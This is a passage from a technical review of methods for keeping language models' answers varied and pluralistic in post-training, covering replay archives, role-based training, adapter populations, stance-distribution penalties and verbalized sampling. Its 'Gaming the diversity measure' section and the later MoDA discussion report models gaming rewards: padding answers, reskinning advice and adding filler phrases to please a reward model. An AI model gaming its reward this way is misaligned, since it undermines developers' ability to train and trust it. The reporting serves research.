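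MaxRL maximises the logarithm of the success rate. In a group of G samples of which K are correct, it gives each correct sample a weight of G/K − 1 and each wrong one −1. With two correct answers out of 16, each correct answer gets a weight of 7, and with eight, each gets 1. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the limit of large groups, this is the same as minimising the forward KL divergence from the model's own distribution over correct answers to the model itself. Forward KL usually discourages a model from leaving out parts of the target, but here the target is only what the model currently does when it succeeds, so a strategy that becomes rare in the model also becomes rare in the target. In d'Aliberti and colleagues' single run of MaxRL on ModeBench's MathIR problems, with a 7-billion-parameter model, pass@8 rose from 23 to 37 per cent but later fell to zero.

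Uniform-correct policy optimisation (UCPO) shifts reinforcement among correct samples to try to make every correct answer equally probable. d'Aliberti and colleagues compared it with SetPO, MaxRL and two other diversity methods on the easiest level of ModeBench, using Qwen2.5-0.5B and five seeds. The methods helped in some domains, but not consistently across all five domains. GAPO, one of the methods, had an effective number of modes 2.9 times its control's on PantryPlan, but showed no similar gains elsewhere.

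This is probably because they all learn from fresh samples, and an answer that no longer appears in the samples can't receive a bonus. Some bonuses may also have been too small. Semantic-MaxEnt, which rewards correct modes that have been rare so far, added less than 0.1 to an answer's advantage, whereas a correct answer in a group with one other success already has an advantage of 0.875.

### Gaming the diversity measure

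A model can earn a diversity reward in unintended ways, just as a robot in novelty search could earn reward by wandering endlessly outside its maze. Differential smoothing, as written, gives a correct answer more reward when the whole text is less probable. Every added token lowers that probability, so a correct answer can earn more just by being longer. A reward based on embeddings can be earned by attaching a new family story to the same advice, and a model can similarly exploit the mistakes of a classifier used to reward diversity.

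Zhou and colleagues prove that a small enough reward for dissimilarity leaves all the probability on correct answers and keeps every correct strategy in use. The proof assumes that solutions using different strategies are always less alike than solutions using the same one. Similarity measured with embeddings often violates this assumption, because embeddings also reflect wording.

Separate reward bands, as in EVOL-RL, limit the damage to quality, but they can't ensure that the added variety is useful. ModeBench's checkers are harder to exploit because they label the solution itself, but they don't measure whether that solution is useful, and d'Aliberti and colleagues warn that a valid alternative may be risky or costly.

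### Contested questions

None of these trials measured whether a model kept a range of stances. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025), which reweights tokens by their estimated effect on entropy, acknowledges that it did not explore training without verifiable rewards. Researchers have tried DARLING and diverse preference optimisation on creative writing, where no program can check the answers, but a model can write varied stories without expressing varied values.

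To use inverse probability scaling on the job question, a developer would first need a way to sort replies by the advice they give. The reward would then determine how often each view appears. If all four kinds of advice earned the same reward, each would end at 25 per cent, including "let the family decide", which only 10 per cent of the base model's replies suggested. If the reward were the exponential of a Bradley–Terry score, raters who split 55–45 would produce a model that splits the same way, assuming the reward model was accurate. This would satisfy distributional pluralism for those raters, but it would not ensure that the model could argue for a view on request.

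Rewarding differences between replies could even reduce Overton pluralism. If a model has learned to set out all four kinds of advice in every reply, its replies are the same by most of these measures. It could then get a higher reward by giving one-sided advice that changes from sample to sample.

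## Trials of archives and populations

A diversity bonus can reward only answers that the model still samples. Evolutionary algorithms such as MAP-Elites keep solutions they found earlier in an archive, and several research teams have added archives to reinforcement learning. Others have trained a set of roles or a population of small models to give different answers.

### Why lost modes do not return

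D'Aliberti and colleagues prove that as a mode becomes rare, both the chance of sampling it and the expected size of its update approach zero. If the probability of a correct answer has fallen to 1 in 1,000, the model can still produce it, but a group of 16 samples will include it only 1.6 per cent of the time, so training almost never reinforces it. If each answer has its own logit, the average gradient for this one is only 0.0004 when its advantage is 0.4.

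A stored copy doesn't have to be sampled again. Training can rehearse it by raising the probability of its text, as SFT does. With k stored answers, the replay loss is

$$L_{\text{replay}}=-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{b}\log\pi(b)$$

and it pushes the logit of stored answer b at a rate of λ(1/k − π(b)), where λ is the weight of the loss. With four stored answers and a weight of 0.1, the push on the rare answer is about 0.025, some sixty times the ordinary gradient. It also grows slightly as the answer becomes rarer, whereas the ordinary gradient shrinks.

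d'Aliberti and colleagues also prove that a fixed archive keeps every stored mode above some minimum probability in this simplified setting. The guaranteed minimum is tiny, less than one in a billion billion for these values. The optimum is more encouraging. If all correct answers earn the same reward, the combined objective is highest when the model divides its probability evenly among the stored ones. Correct answers outside the archive end at zero, so the choice of what to store matters a great deal.

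The replay loss is, apart from a constant, the reversed KL penalty with the archive in place of the reference model. The developer who builds the archive therefore decides how large a share a rare answer gets, whereas an ordinary reference model would keep that share low.

### An archive built before training

The method in *EliteReplay* fills its archive before reinforcement learning begins. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B-Base to turn questions into SQL, a language for querying databases. A program runs each query and marks it correct if the result matches that of a reference query. Training used 5,000 questions from a dataset called BIRD, and the archive covered 1,000 of them. The procedure has five steps:

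1. The base model writes eight queries for each question, and the program discards the incorrect ones.
2. A second language model describes a sample of the correct queries and condenses the descriptions into 24 approaches, such as joining tables or checking whether a related record exists. The approach and structural features of a query, such as subqueries, determine its cell.
3. For each question, the search picks an approach that is missing from the archive. It shows the base model the question, the approach and, where possible, a correct query that works differently, and asks for a new query.
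4. A correct query goes into the cell for the approach it actually uses, which may not be the one requested. It fills an empty cell or replaces a longer query.
5. After eight rounds of eight attempts per question, GRPO starts from the base model. Each training step also rehearses 128 archived queries, with a weight of 0.05 for the replay loss and 0.95 for the GRPO loss.

The search increased the number of filled cells from 1,132 to 2,708. Naming an approach probably helped, because Gurkan and colleagues found that language models often return to the same few structures when asked for a small change.

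Training with an archive raised accuracy on one try from 25.3 to 52.5 per cent. In 128 tries, the archive-trained model used an average of 9.1 different correct strategies per question. MaxRL, the best of four comparison methods, used 6.2, although it solved almost as many questions (73.7 per cent, compared with 74.8). The archive-trained model retained 62 per cent of the base model's correct strategies, while the comparison methods retained 34 to 39 per cent. Even an unchanged model would score below 100 per cent on this measure, because a strategy that appears on average once in 128 samples has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from the next 128.

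One test in *EliteReplay* comes closer to pluralism because its questions have two valid readings. For example, "employees of a department" could mean the current staff or everyone who has ever worked there. Within 128 samples, the archive-trained model gave correct queries for both readings on 27.0 per cent of these questions, compared with 14.2 per cent for the best comparison method and 4.2 per cent for GRPO. The base model did so on 37.0 per cent, so training with the archive still lost more than a quarter of the base model's coverage. A user who receives a single query still sees only one reading.

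The researchers then varied how they used stored answers:

| Training | Correct on one try | Solved within 128 tries | Correct strategies in 128 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with replay of the archive | 52.5% | 74.8% | 9.1 |
| GRPO with replay of ordinary base-model samples | 51.7% | 75.6% | 7.4 |
| SFT on the archive, then GRPO without replay | 56.9% | 68.5% | 3.0 |

Models trained with GRPO alone ended with 3.0 strategies, the same number as models shown varied solutions before reinforcement learning, so the early exposure had no lasting effect on variety. Of the 6.1 strategies gained over GRPO, 4.4 came from replaying ordinary correct samples and the other 1.7 from the MAP-Elites search. The archive of ordinary samples and the MAP-Elites archive each held 1,500 correct queries and took the same number of attempts to build.

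Replay can affect more than the stored examples. Although the archive contained only SQL, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 28.3 to 35.5 per cent, while three of the comparison methods fell to between 25 and 27. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) tested this effect on mathematics, using a method that rehearses a base-model solution when training has suppressed it. Correct base-model solutions that were never rehearsed also remained more likely, including solutions to new questions. The benefit of replay, like the loss of variety, can therefore spread through shared weights.

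### An archive filled during training

D'Aliberti and colleagues propose Re:Max, which starts with an empty archive. When the model samples a correct answer in a new mode, the method stores one copy, up to 16 modes per problem. Each update replays the stored answers to one problem, weighted equally. Re:Max adds this replay to MaxRL, and Re:Dr adds it to Dr. GRPO. The table gives the gains over the same algorithm without replay, averaged over ModeBench's five domains.

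| Model | Re:Dr: pass@8, in points | Re:Dr: pairwise diversity | Re:Max: pass@8, in points | Re:Max: pairwise diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +34 | +0.29 | +31 | +0.30 |
| Falcon3-1B | +44 | +0.27 | +13 | +0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +28 | +0.13 | +15 | +0.09 |

The gains in diversity were smaller in the two larger models. In single runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, replay helped in three of the four domains tested. On MathIR, MaxRL's pass@8 fell to zero, while Re:Max reached 74 per cent. Re:Max's pairwise diversity was only 0.017, so replay preserved the ability to solve the problems but almost none of the variety.

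d'Aliberti and colleagues compared Re:Max with eight other training methods on the smallest model. Averaged over the five domains, it beat all eight on both pass@8 and diversity. It raised pairwise diversity by 0.32 over Dr. GRPO. GAPO came closest, at 0.23, with nearly all of its gain in two domains, and no other method gained more than 0.07. The team didn't tune the other methods for ModeBench, so better settings might narrow the gap. Extra sampling is not a substitute for replay. With 50 per cent more samples, Dr. GRPO's diversity stayed below 0.02, while Re:Dr reached 0.38.

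Equal weighting accounts for part of the improvement. When the team weighted stored modes by how often the model sampled them, replay repeated the model's existing imbalance. Equal weighting produced 0.32 more correct modes per problem across eight answers, with no measurable loss of accuracy. Diversity was 0.004 without replay, 0.218 when the archive kept only the first correct answer to each problem, and 0.372 with the full archive. As in the SQL experiment, replaying almost any earlier success gave most of the benefit, and a balanced archive added to it.

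A strong KL penalty can do better than an archive if the starting model is already varied. On PantryPlan, a coefficient of 0.3 gave a diversity of 0.93 and a pass@8 of 83 per cent, compared with 0.56 and 80 per cent for Re:Dr. On MathIR, the same coefficient cut pass@8 to 21 per cent, while Re:Dr reached 82 per cent.

The team also tested whether the extra modes helped when circumstances changed, much as Cully and colleagues did by damaging their robot. They removed one option from each problem, such as an ingredient or a colour, and checked whether any of four earlier correct answers still worked. At least one still worked more often with Re:Dr than with Dr. GRPO, by 8 to 20 percentage points in four domains. On MathIR the difference was close to zero.

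These results depend on how ModeBench defines a mode. In the Python domain, returning 3 and returning 6 as a factor of 18 count as two modes. When the team treated such pairs as one mode, Re:Dr's advantage fell from 0.43 to 0.08 modes per eight answers on second-level problems, and from 0.42 to zero on third-level problems.

Ordinary mathematics benchmarks check only the final answer, so all correct solutions to a problem count as one mode and the archive can store only one. Re:Max added little to MaxRL on these benchmarks. On AMC23, for example, adding replay left MaxRL's pass@32 unchanged.

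### Six roles in one model

MoDA, the method in *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), doesn't need a checker or an archive. It trains one model to answer as six numbered roles, using system prompts such as "You are role 3". The six answers to a request form one GRPO group, and answer i receives the reward

$$r_i=\lambda_q q_i+\lambda_d\,g_i\,d_i+\text{penalties},\qquad d_i=\min_{j\ne i}\frac{1-e_i\cdot e_j}{2}$$

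Here q is a quality reward based on a reward model's score, e is an answer's embedding, and d is the distance to the most similar of the other five answers. The gate g is 1 if the score passes a threshold and 0 otherwise, so a poor answer gets no reward for being different. The threshold depends on how the reward model scores five answers to the same request from the original model. The penalties are negative terms for excessive length, switching language and formatting errors.

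The roles share weights, but each has its own prompt and can end up with a different answer. Without a role prompt, the model gives one ordinary reply.

The researchers started from Qwen3-8B, which was already post-trained, and used 10,000 requests. When asked for a shade of blue a hundred times, the trained model named 40 different shades and the original named 18. The next table compares embedding distances with written-out reasoning switched off, and includes a model trained with diverse preference optimisation.

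| Task | Original model | Diverse preference optimisation | MoDA | Quality, original → MoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite-Chat (open-ended requests) | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.48 | not rated |
| NoveltyBench | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 4.58 → 5.47 |
| HypoBench (hypotheses from data) | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 4.03 → 3.80 |
| PreScience (ideas for research papers) | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 4.25 → 3.96 |

MoDA gave the most varied answers on the first three tasks but did worse than all the other trained methods on PreScience. Its average accuracy on seven general benchmarks rose from 62.9 to 73.2 per cent, so the added variety didn't make its single answers less accurate.

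Part of the gain comes from using embedding distance both in the reward and in the table, so training targets something close to what is measured. When measured with a classifier trained to judge whether one answer implies another, the change on Infinite-Chat was much smaller, from 0.40 to 0.47. With written-out reasoning switched on, embedding distance on NoveltyBench rose from 0.26 to 0.80, but quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39.

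The examples also show some weak variety. Asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times. The six roles named six different books, but four of the titles contained "night" or "midnight", and one was a recent crime thriller that hardly fits the request.

Embedding distance was much lower with the role prompts alone than with the training. Removing the quality reward made the answers even more varied, but accuracy collapsed when the model answered in its roles. A reward model is also easier to exploit than a program that runs a query. *Forty Shades of Blue* also reports that a model based on GLM-4-9B learned to add needless opening phrases because the reward model favours long answers.

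For the job question, six roles might produce six kinds of advice, or the same advice with six family stories. The roles have numbers instead of descriptions, so a user wouldn't know which one to choose for the filial-duty view. MoDA might therefore widen the range of answers without making the model more steerable.

### A population of adapters

*EvoPref* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) avoids shared weights by evolving a population of adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour while its own weights stay fixed. Improving one adapter doesn't alter the others, as with the robot's stored gaits.

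The population has 32 adapters for Mistral-7B-Instruct. In each of 50 generations, the algorithm scores them for helpfulness with a reward model, for harmlessness with a safety classifier and for honesty with 100 questions from TruthfulQA. It favours adapters that no other adapter beats on all three scores and, among those, ones with unusual combinations of scores. It then makes new adapters by adding random noise or averaging the weights of two parents. A separate archive divides each score into ten intervals, which gives 1,000 cells, and keeps one adapter per cell. The final archives held about 187 adapters on average.

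Guo and colleagues sorted test prompts into 50 clusters and counted a cluster as covered if accuracy on it exceeded 60 per cent. Their archive covered 82.5 per cent of clusters, compared with 70.0 per cent for ORPO, a relative of DPO that produces one model. They conclude that evolving a population finds more diverse ways to align a model than gradient descent does.

The comparison may favour the archive because it contains many models. In Guo and colleagues' theoretical argument, a set of models covers a mode if any member represents it. If the experiment counts clusters the same way, two models that each cover 70 per cent of them and fail independently would together cover 91 per cent. Real failures would overlap, so the gain would be smaller. Guo and colleagues ran ORPO 30 times and could have pooled those models for a fairer test.

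Guo and colleagues' other results leave the cause unclear. Without the archive, coverage fell to 71.2 per cent, even though the population still had 32 members. The archive may preserve useful adapters, or counting more models may raise the score. Random search reached 68.8 per cent, slightly above DPO at 67.1, so the starting model probably covered most clusters already. All the figures come from a measure they chose, which uses no human ratings.

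High coverage would also not mean that the archive contains different views, because its cells record only helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Two adapters with similar scores compete for the same cell, even if one advises staying near ageing parents and the other advises moving away. The archive preserves different trade-offs between the scores, including adapters that are more helpful but less safe. Dhingra's argument that safety rules should apply consistently is a reason not to treat all of that variety as desirable.

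Someone must also choose which adapter each user gets. Guo and colleagues leave this to whoever deploys the model, but they advise inspecting the archive for harmful adapters first and suggest cautious adapters for high-risk uses. If a company picks one adapter for everyone, its users still face a single default. Users could choose for themselves, but they would need descriptions of nearly 200 adapters in terms they care about. An automatic system could match adapters to users' apparent opinions, but users may then hear only their own views, a concern Vishwarupe and colleagues raise.

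### Categories for contested values

The two archives of solutions use a program to decide which answers are correct. ModeBench's program also labels each answer's mode, and the SQL archive uses a language model for part of the labelling. An archive of replies to the job question would need another way to judge which replies are good enough and which express different views.

The choice of categories would affect how often each view appears. If the archive has one cell for each of the four kinds of advice and the cells are rehearsed equally, "stay" gets a quarter of the rehearsal. If the developer splits "stay" into staying out of duty, out of affection and out of caution, it fills three of six cells and gets half. If "go" and "go for a fixed term" share a cell, the archive keeps only one of them, and the trained model could lose the other.

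A language model could propose the categories, as it did for SQL approaches. A mistaken label matters less for SQL, because every stored query is still correct. PERSPECTRA found that models overcount viewpoints, which could create spurious cells in an archive of opinions. People could define the categories instead, as in Poole-Dayan and colleagues' survey, and the archive could keep, for each viewpoint, one reply that people with that viewpoint accept. This would require a panel for each question.

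A reward model could replace the checker, as MoDA's gate shows, but a view it scored too low would earn no reward for being different. This could exclude the views that most need protection, because the evaluators in Kim and colleagues' test tended to favour common arguments over unique ones.

Unequal rewards would also weaken replay. In the trials with a checker, every correct answer earned the same basic reward. Suppose instead that raters favour "stay" by 55 to 45, and the archive holds one reply for each side. With a replay weight of 0.05 and no other penalty, the optimal model outputs "stay" 89 per cent of the time, as under the reversed KL penalty. A weight of 0.5 would reduce this to 60 per cent, but the reward would then have much less influence over everything else the model learns.

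One advantage of replay for contested questions is that people can write the stored replies, so an archive can include a view that the base model almost never expresses. An archive could also store requests for a particular perspective with good answers to them, which would train steerability directly. None of these trials tested either use. Their evidence that the benefits of replay carry over to new questions comes from mathematics and SQL, where one method can solve many problems. The benefits may carry over less between contested questions, for example from a stored reply about ageing parents to minority views on gun control.

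## Trials of methods aimed at perspectives, and of changes at sampling time

Replay protects only stored answers. A developer can instead add a target frequency for each view to the training objective, or train the model on the recorded answers of many people. Other methods avoid the compute of further training by changing only the prompt or the way the model samples its answers.

### Setting a share for each stance

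Stance-distribution matching, which Dierking and colleagues propose alongside their experiments on cultural dilemmas, adds a second penalty to the RLHF objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

Here p is the share of the model's replies that take each stance, q is the developer's target for those shares, and κ is the weight of the new penalty. They prove that the best shares lie between the target and the shares that ordinary RLHF would produce:

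$$p(s)\;\propto\;p_{\mathrm{RLHF}}(s)^{1-w}\,q(s)^{w},\qquad w=\frac{\kappa}{\beta+\kappa}$$

The table applies this to the job example, with a KL coefficient β of 0.04 and the base model's shares as the target.

| Weight κ | Stay | Go | Fixed term | Family decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 6% | 3% | 1% |
| 0.04 | 71% | 16% | 9% | 4% |
| 0.36 | 46% | 27% | 18% | 9% |
| Very large | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |

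The penalty depends only on the total for each stance, so the replies within a stance keep the proportions that RLHF gives them. The method therefore preserves the range of advice without preserving the variety of reasons given for it. For example, if nine in ten "stay" replies appeal to duty under ordinary RLHF, nine in ten still do with the penalty.

It also preserves every stance in the target as β approaches zero, whereas ordinary RLHF would eliminate all but the highest-scoring one. The share each stance keeps depends on κ. With an even target and raters split 55–45, the model also splits 55–45 when κ is 1, but splits 98–2 when κ is 0.05.

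One language model classifies prompts by whether they involve the chosen value, and another rates each reply on a seven-point scale between the two poles. Estimating shares separately for each prompt would take too many samples, so the method pools the replies to all relevant prompts. A model can therefore meet a target of an even split by always taking one side on half the questions and the other side on the rest. Dierking and colleagues consider the pooled target more natural, because users rarely ask the same thing repeatedly. But users who ask the same question could still all get the same advice.

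Two preliminary runs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model each rewarded one pole of one cultural dimension and set a target for another. The model's default probability of choosing the rewarded pole rose from 43 to 97 per cent in one run and from 82 to 91 per cent in the other. Divergence from the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24 for acceptance of hierarchy and from 1.12 to 0.67 for individual freedom versus duty to a group.

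These are gains in distributional pluralism toward a target the developer chose. The method may have reduced Overton pluralism, because neither target included replies in the middle of the scale, where the judge puts replies that give real weight to both poles. Most of the gain in the second run came from a drop in these neutral replies, from 24 to 14 per cent. Dierking and colleagues did not test whether the method preserves steerability.

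### Serving the worst-off group

The MaxMin objective of Chakraborty and colleagues needs no target shares. It sorts raters into groups with similar preferences, fits a reward model r_u to each group u, and maximises the reward of whichever group does worst:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{u}\;\mathbb{E}[r_u]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The method finds the groups by alternately assigning raters to groups and refitting the reward models. It is motivated by a theorem showing that, under a single reward model, a group with distinctive preferences must be served less well than by a model trained for it alone. The minimum shortfall is larger when the group's preferences differ more from those of other raters and when the group makes up a smaller share of the raters.

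Suppose 80 raters value "stay" at 1 and "go" at 0, and 20 raters value them the other way round. If we ignore the KL penalty, maximising the average reward gives "stay" every time, while MaxMin gives each answer half the time. MaxMin would still split evenly if the minority were a single rater, so its answers need not match the proportions of views in the population. If both groups value a third answer, a fixed term abroad, at 0.6, MaxMin gives that answer every time, because an even split between "stay" and "go" gives each group only 0.5. The film reviews that were both positive and short were a similar compromise. MaxMin maximises the reward of the least satisfied group, which may or may not require varied answers.

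The rule also compares different groups' scores, which may not be comparable. A Bradley–Terry reward model learns only differences between scores, so adding 5 to all of one group's scores changes none of the model's predictions but can change which group counts as worst off. *MPO* (2025), which proposes a way to combine preferences using less compute, adds that training several reward models takes a lot of compute and that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable.

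### Training on many people's answers

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) uses SFT to preserve variety, although this was the stage that removed most of the variety in the Olmo models. The training data cover more than 90 tasks with many acceptable answers, including survey responses, poems and random draws from a distribution. Each training text describes a task and then lists answers in random order, often all from one person. The model learns to predict the answers but not the description or the questions.

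When the model predicts the first answer, it sees only the description, so it does best by giving each answer a probability equal to the share of people who give it. For later answers, it does best by adjusting to the ones it has already seen, an ability the researchers call in-context steerability. For example, after reading that someone puts family before career on three questions, it should raise the probability of "stay" on the next.

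They started from the base versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B and tested the trained models on tasks from data sources held out of training. The table shows averages over the three models. Its last row gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the square of the distance used in the opinion studies.

| | Base model | Developer's post-trained version | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
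| Different valid answers in 100, from a description alone | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
| The same, with three examples added | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |
| Divergence from the target distribution | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.069 |

The base models did poorly when given only a description because fewer than one in five of their answers were valid. Spectrum Tuning matched the range of answers from people in the datasets (distributional pluralism) slightly better than the base models and much better than the developers' versions. Steerability mostly stayed at the base model's level. In 15 comparisons on multiple-choice tasks, Spectrum Tuning was significantly more accurate than the base model in three and less accurate in two. The developers' versions did worse than their base models in 35 of 76 such comparisons and better in seven.

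However, the tuned models were weaker assistants than the developers' versions. They scored lower on general benchmarks, about level with base models, and often ignored instructions such as "in five words". Sorensen and colleagues suggest that giving the best single reply and covering many answers may conflict so deeply that developers will need a separate model for each.

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a much smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, directly on the percentages of Americans who chose each option in Pew polls. On questions held back from training, the average Wasserstein distance from the public's answers was 0.13, compared with 0.22 across the dataset before training. Jo also separately trained on one topic at a time and tested on seven others. The match with the public's answers improved for nearly every combination,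 and it improved most when the model was trained on politics or COVID-19 and tested on trust in institutions.

Some of that transfer may come from a general flattening of the model's answers rather than from knowledge of the public. Raising the temperature equally for all questions cut the distance from 0.22 to 0.17, even though this teaches the model nothing about any topic.

Training also had side effects. The poll-trained model became less accurate on most of the general-knowledge topics sampled. Another version was trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, which asks 100 people questions such as what someone might read besides books. This version broke off about a third of its short stories early and usually gave only the set-up of a joke, although its jokes were more varied than before.

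### A panel of community models

*Modular Pluralism* (2024) leaves the main model as it is and consults six smaller ones. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B on news and social media from the American left, centre and right, making one model for each combination. Each model comments on the user's question, and the main model uses the comments in one of three ways:

- For Overton pluralism, it summarises all six comments in one reply.
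- For steerable pluralism, it picks the comment that best fits the requested perspective and answers from that.
- For distributional pluralism, it produces a separate set of answer probabilities after reading each comment, and the system averages them with weights for each community's size.

Averaging can restore a spread of answers even if each comment leads the main model to strongly favour one answer. If half the weight goes to comments that lead the model to output "stay" 98 per cent of the time, and half to comments that lead it to output "go" just as often, the average is 50–50.

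All three kinds of pluralism improved. With Llama 2 13B, replies covered 28 per cent more of a list of relevant values than those from the best alternative method, and with ChatGPT they covered 50 per cent more. Llama gave a demographic group's most common survey answer 50.8 per cent of the time, up from 45.6, and ChatGPT did so 56.4 per cent of the time, up from 53.1. Distances from target distributions fell by at least 11 per cent.

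The developer chooses the communities and their weights. Adding a missing community takes only one more small model, but Jo objects that the method assumes each small model represents its population well, which is hard to test. A model trained on partisan posts may overrepresent the people who post most.

### Raising the temperature

Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. If this applied directly to the four kinds of advice, a temperature of 2 would turn 90-6-3-1 into about 65-17-12-7. But no temperature could make "go" more common than "stay", so, as Jo notes, none can match a public that ranks the options differently from the model.

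Raising the temperature causes a further problem in free-text replies, because temperature acts on every token, not on the stance directly. Suppose each token has a 0.1 per cent chance of being a mistake that ruins the reply at a temperature of 1. About 18 per cent of 200-token replies would then be ruined. At a temperature of 2, the chance per token rises to about 3 per cent, and nearly all such replies would be ruined.

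This matches the result for text-davinci-002, whose output became nonsensical before it regained variety. Sorensen and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.5 to 10, and Spectrum Tuning still produced the largest number of distinct valid answers when each model used its best temperature. In the Think models that Karouzos and colleagues studied, removing the written-out reasoning also had little effect on variety, except in summaries.

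### Asking for other views

A prompt can change the stance a reply takes, but in *Modular Pluralism*, simply asking for a reply that reflects diverse values and perspectives gave no stable improvement. It often produced a rigid "on one hand, on the other" template, and it lowered ChatGPT's match with demographic groups from 53.1 to 48.9 per cent.

Examples work better than instructions. Mahbub and colleagues put examples of a group's likely answers into the prompt without surveying the group. A base model guessed the answers, and a search kept the set in which each answer was easiest to predict from the others. These guesses steered a post-trained model about as well as real survey answers did. Accuracy on international questions was 71.7 per cent with the guesses and 71.2 per cent with real answers, and on American questions it was 81.9 and 81.0 per cent. When the guesses in a set were equally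 accurate but less consistent with one another, the steered model's accuracy was about eight points lower.

Pretraining had therefore taught the base model much about what these groups think, and the final model could still use that knowledge after post-training. But real people hold inconsistent views, so choosing examples for consistency may make a group's views seem more coherent than they are. The method also lowered OLMo 3 7B's performance on three of four benchmarks.

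Users can also consult several models. In both ModeBench and Kim and colleagues' debates, several models together covered more than a single model did. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) proposes training a router to choose among models. Mixing models helps less when models from different developers share a default, such as the metaphor of time as a river.

### Verbalised sampling

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, suggest asking a model for five responses with their probabilities instead of one response. They trace mode collapse to typicality bias, raters' preference for familiar text, and model the reward as

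$$r(y)=r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

where the base model's log-probability stands for how typical an answer is. By the Gibbs formula, the optimal model is then

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}\,e^{r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)/\beta},\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

If several answers are equally good, any positive α makes the common ones more common. With γ = 2, the base model's probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% become about 53%, 30%, 13% and 3%, the same result as halving the sampling temperature.

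The researchers estimated α from 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had judged equally correct. Raters found the more typical response more helpful, and α was 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the base model used to measure typicality.

That is good evidence of the bias, but it doesn't show how much collapse the bias causes. The estimates use log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. With a KL coefficient of 0.05, putting 0.57 directly into the formula gives a γ of 12.4, which would raise "stay" from 40 to 97 per cent. For answers of 100 tokens, the same bias gives a γ of only 1.11, which would raise "stay" to 42 per cent if each kind of advice had a single wording. Typicality bias also can't explain the variety that models lose during SFT, before training uses any comparisons.

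The remedy can work even if the explanation is incomplete. A model with little variety gives the most typical joke when asked for one, but when asked for five, its most typical reply contains five different jokes. The table gives embedding diversity as a percentage and human ratings, from 1 to 4, of how dissimilar two outputs are.

| | One at a time | A list of five | A list of five with probabilities |
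|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, embeddings | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories, embeddings | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes, embeddings | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Poems, human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a plain list, without probabilities, gives 59 to 89 per cent of the improvement when diversity is measured by embeddings. In human ratings, the probabilities account for more of the improvement for poems and stories. Two other teams tested the method. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *PRISM* that it raised the diversity of stories by 11 to 15 points in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, without lowering quality. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, it did no better overall than a request for all possible answers. On simple questions with up to 100 answers, GPT-4o's coverage was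 93 per cent with that request and 87 per cent when the prompt also asked for probabilities.

The probabilities may matter more for simulating people, because in Jang and colleagues' test GPT-4o's estimates of poll results were much closer to the real results than its personas' answers were. In simulated conversations about giving to charity, verbalised sampling brought the spread of donations closer to that of real participants. On the job question, the method might list all four kinds of advice, but the percentages would reflect whatever population the model had learned from, which neither the developer nor the user chose.

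### Suppressed or erased

If a prompt alone brings a view back, training can't have erased it. *Verbalized Sampling* reports recovering 66.8 per cent of the base model's diversity without changing any weights, which means training had only suppressed much of the diversity that seemed lost. The figure doesn't show that the same content returned, because a model could reach the same diversity with different stories.

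Instructions alone do not restore all behaviour. They failed with Zhou and Li's Countdown models, and with Dierking and colleagues' one-sided models until those received recognition tuning. Sorensen and colleagues also applied Spectrum Tuning to the developers' post-trained models. The resulting models came as close to the target distributions as models tuned from the base versions, and gave nearly as many valid answers (33.4 in 100, compared with 36.7). Post-training had not done lasting damage, though the nearly 39,000 training texts could have taught new behaviour as well as revived old behaviour.

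A prompt that works helps only people who think to ask. Someone who doesn't know that a fixed term abroad is an option, for example, has no reason to request it. Whether a model can produce a view is still hardest to judge when the view is rare, because a prompt that fails to produce it may be the wrong prompt.

### Harmful views and false balance

Methods that restore suppressed views can also restore those that developers suppressed deliberately. MaxMin is especially prone to this, because a small group of raters who enjoy abusive replies would count as the worst-off group until the model gave them such replies. Methods that match a model's answers to a population's views also reproduce that population's prejudices.

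One reply is to limit where and how a target applies. In stance-distribution matching, the penalty covers only prompts that involve the chosen value, and the developer can leave a stance out. The reward still favours the better replies within each stance, so an abusive argument for staying near one's parents would earn a lower reward than a civil one. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that its prompting method causes no loss of safety or factual accuracy. Sorensen and colleagues leave open whether companies can offer highly steerable models that match populations while keeping their safety limits.

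Another reply is that listening to more people can make a model safer. Ali and colleagues reduced toxicity more by keeping every rater's score than by taking a majority vote. But their raters disagreed about what counts as harm. Men rated the same responses as 18 per cent less toxic than women did, and models trained on women's ratings scored 3.4 points better on toxicity than models trained on men's. Agreement within each sex was also only 0.38, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement, so even a separate target for each sex would hide most of the disagreement.

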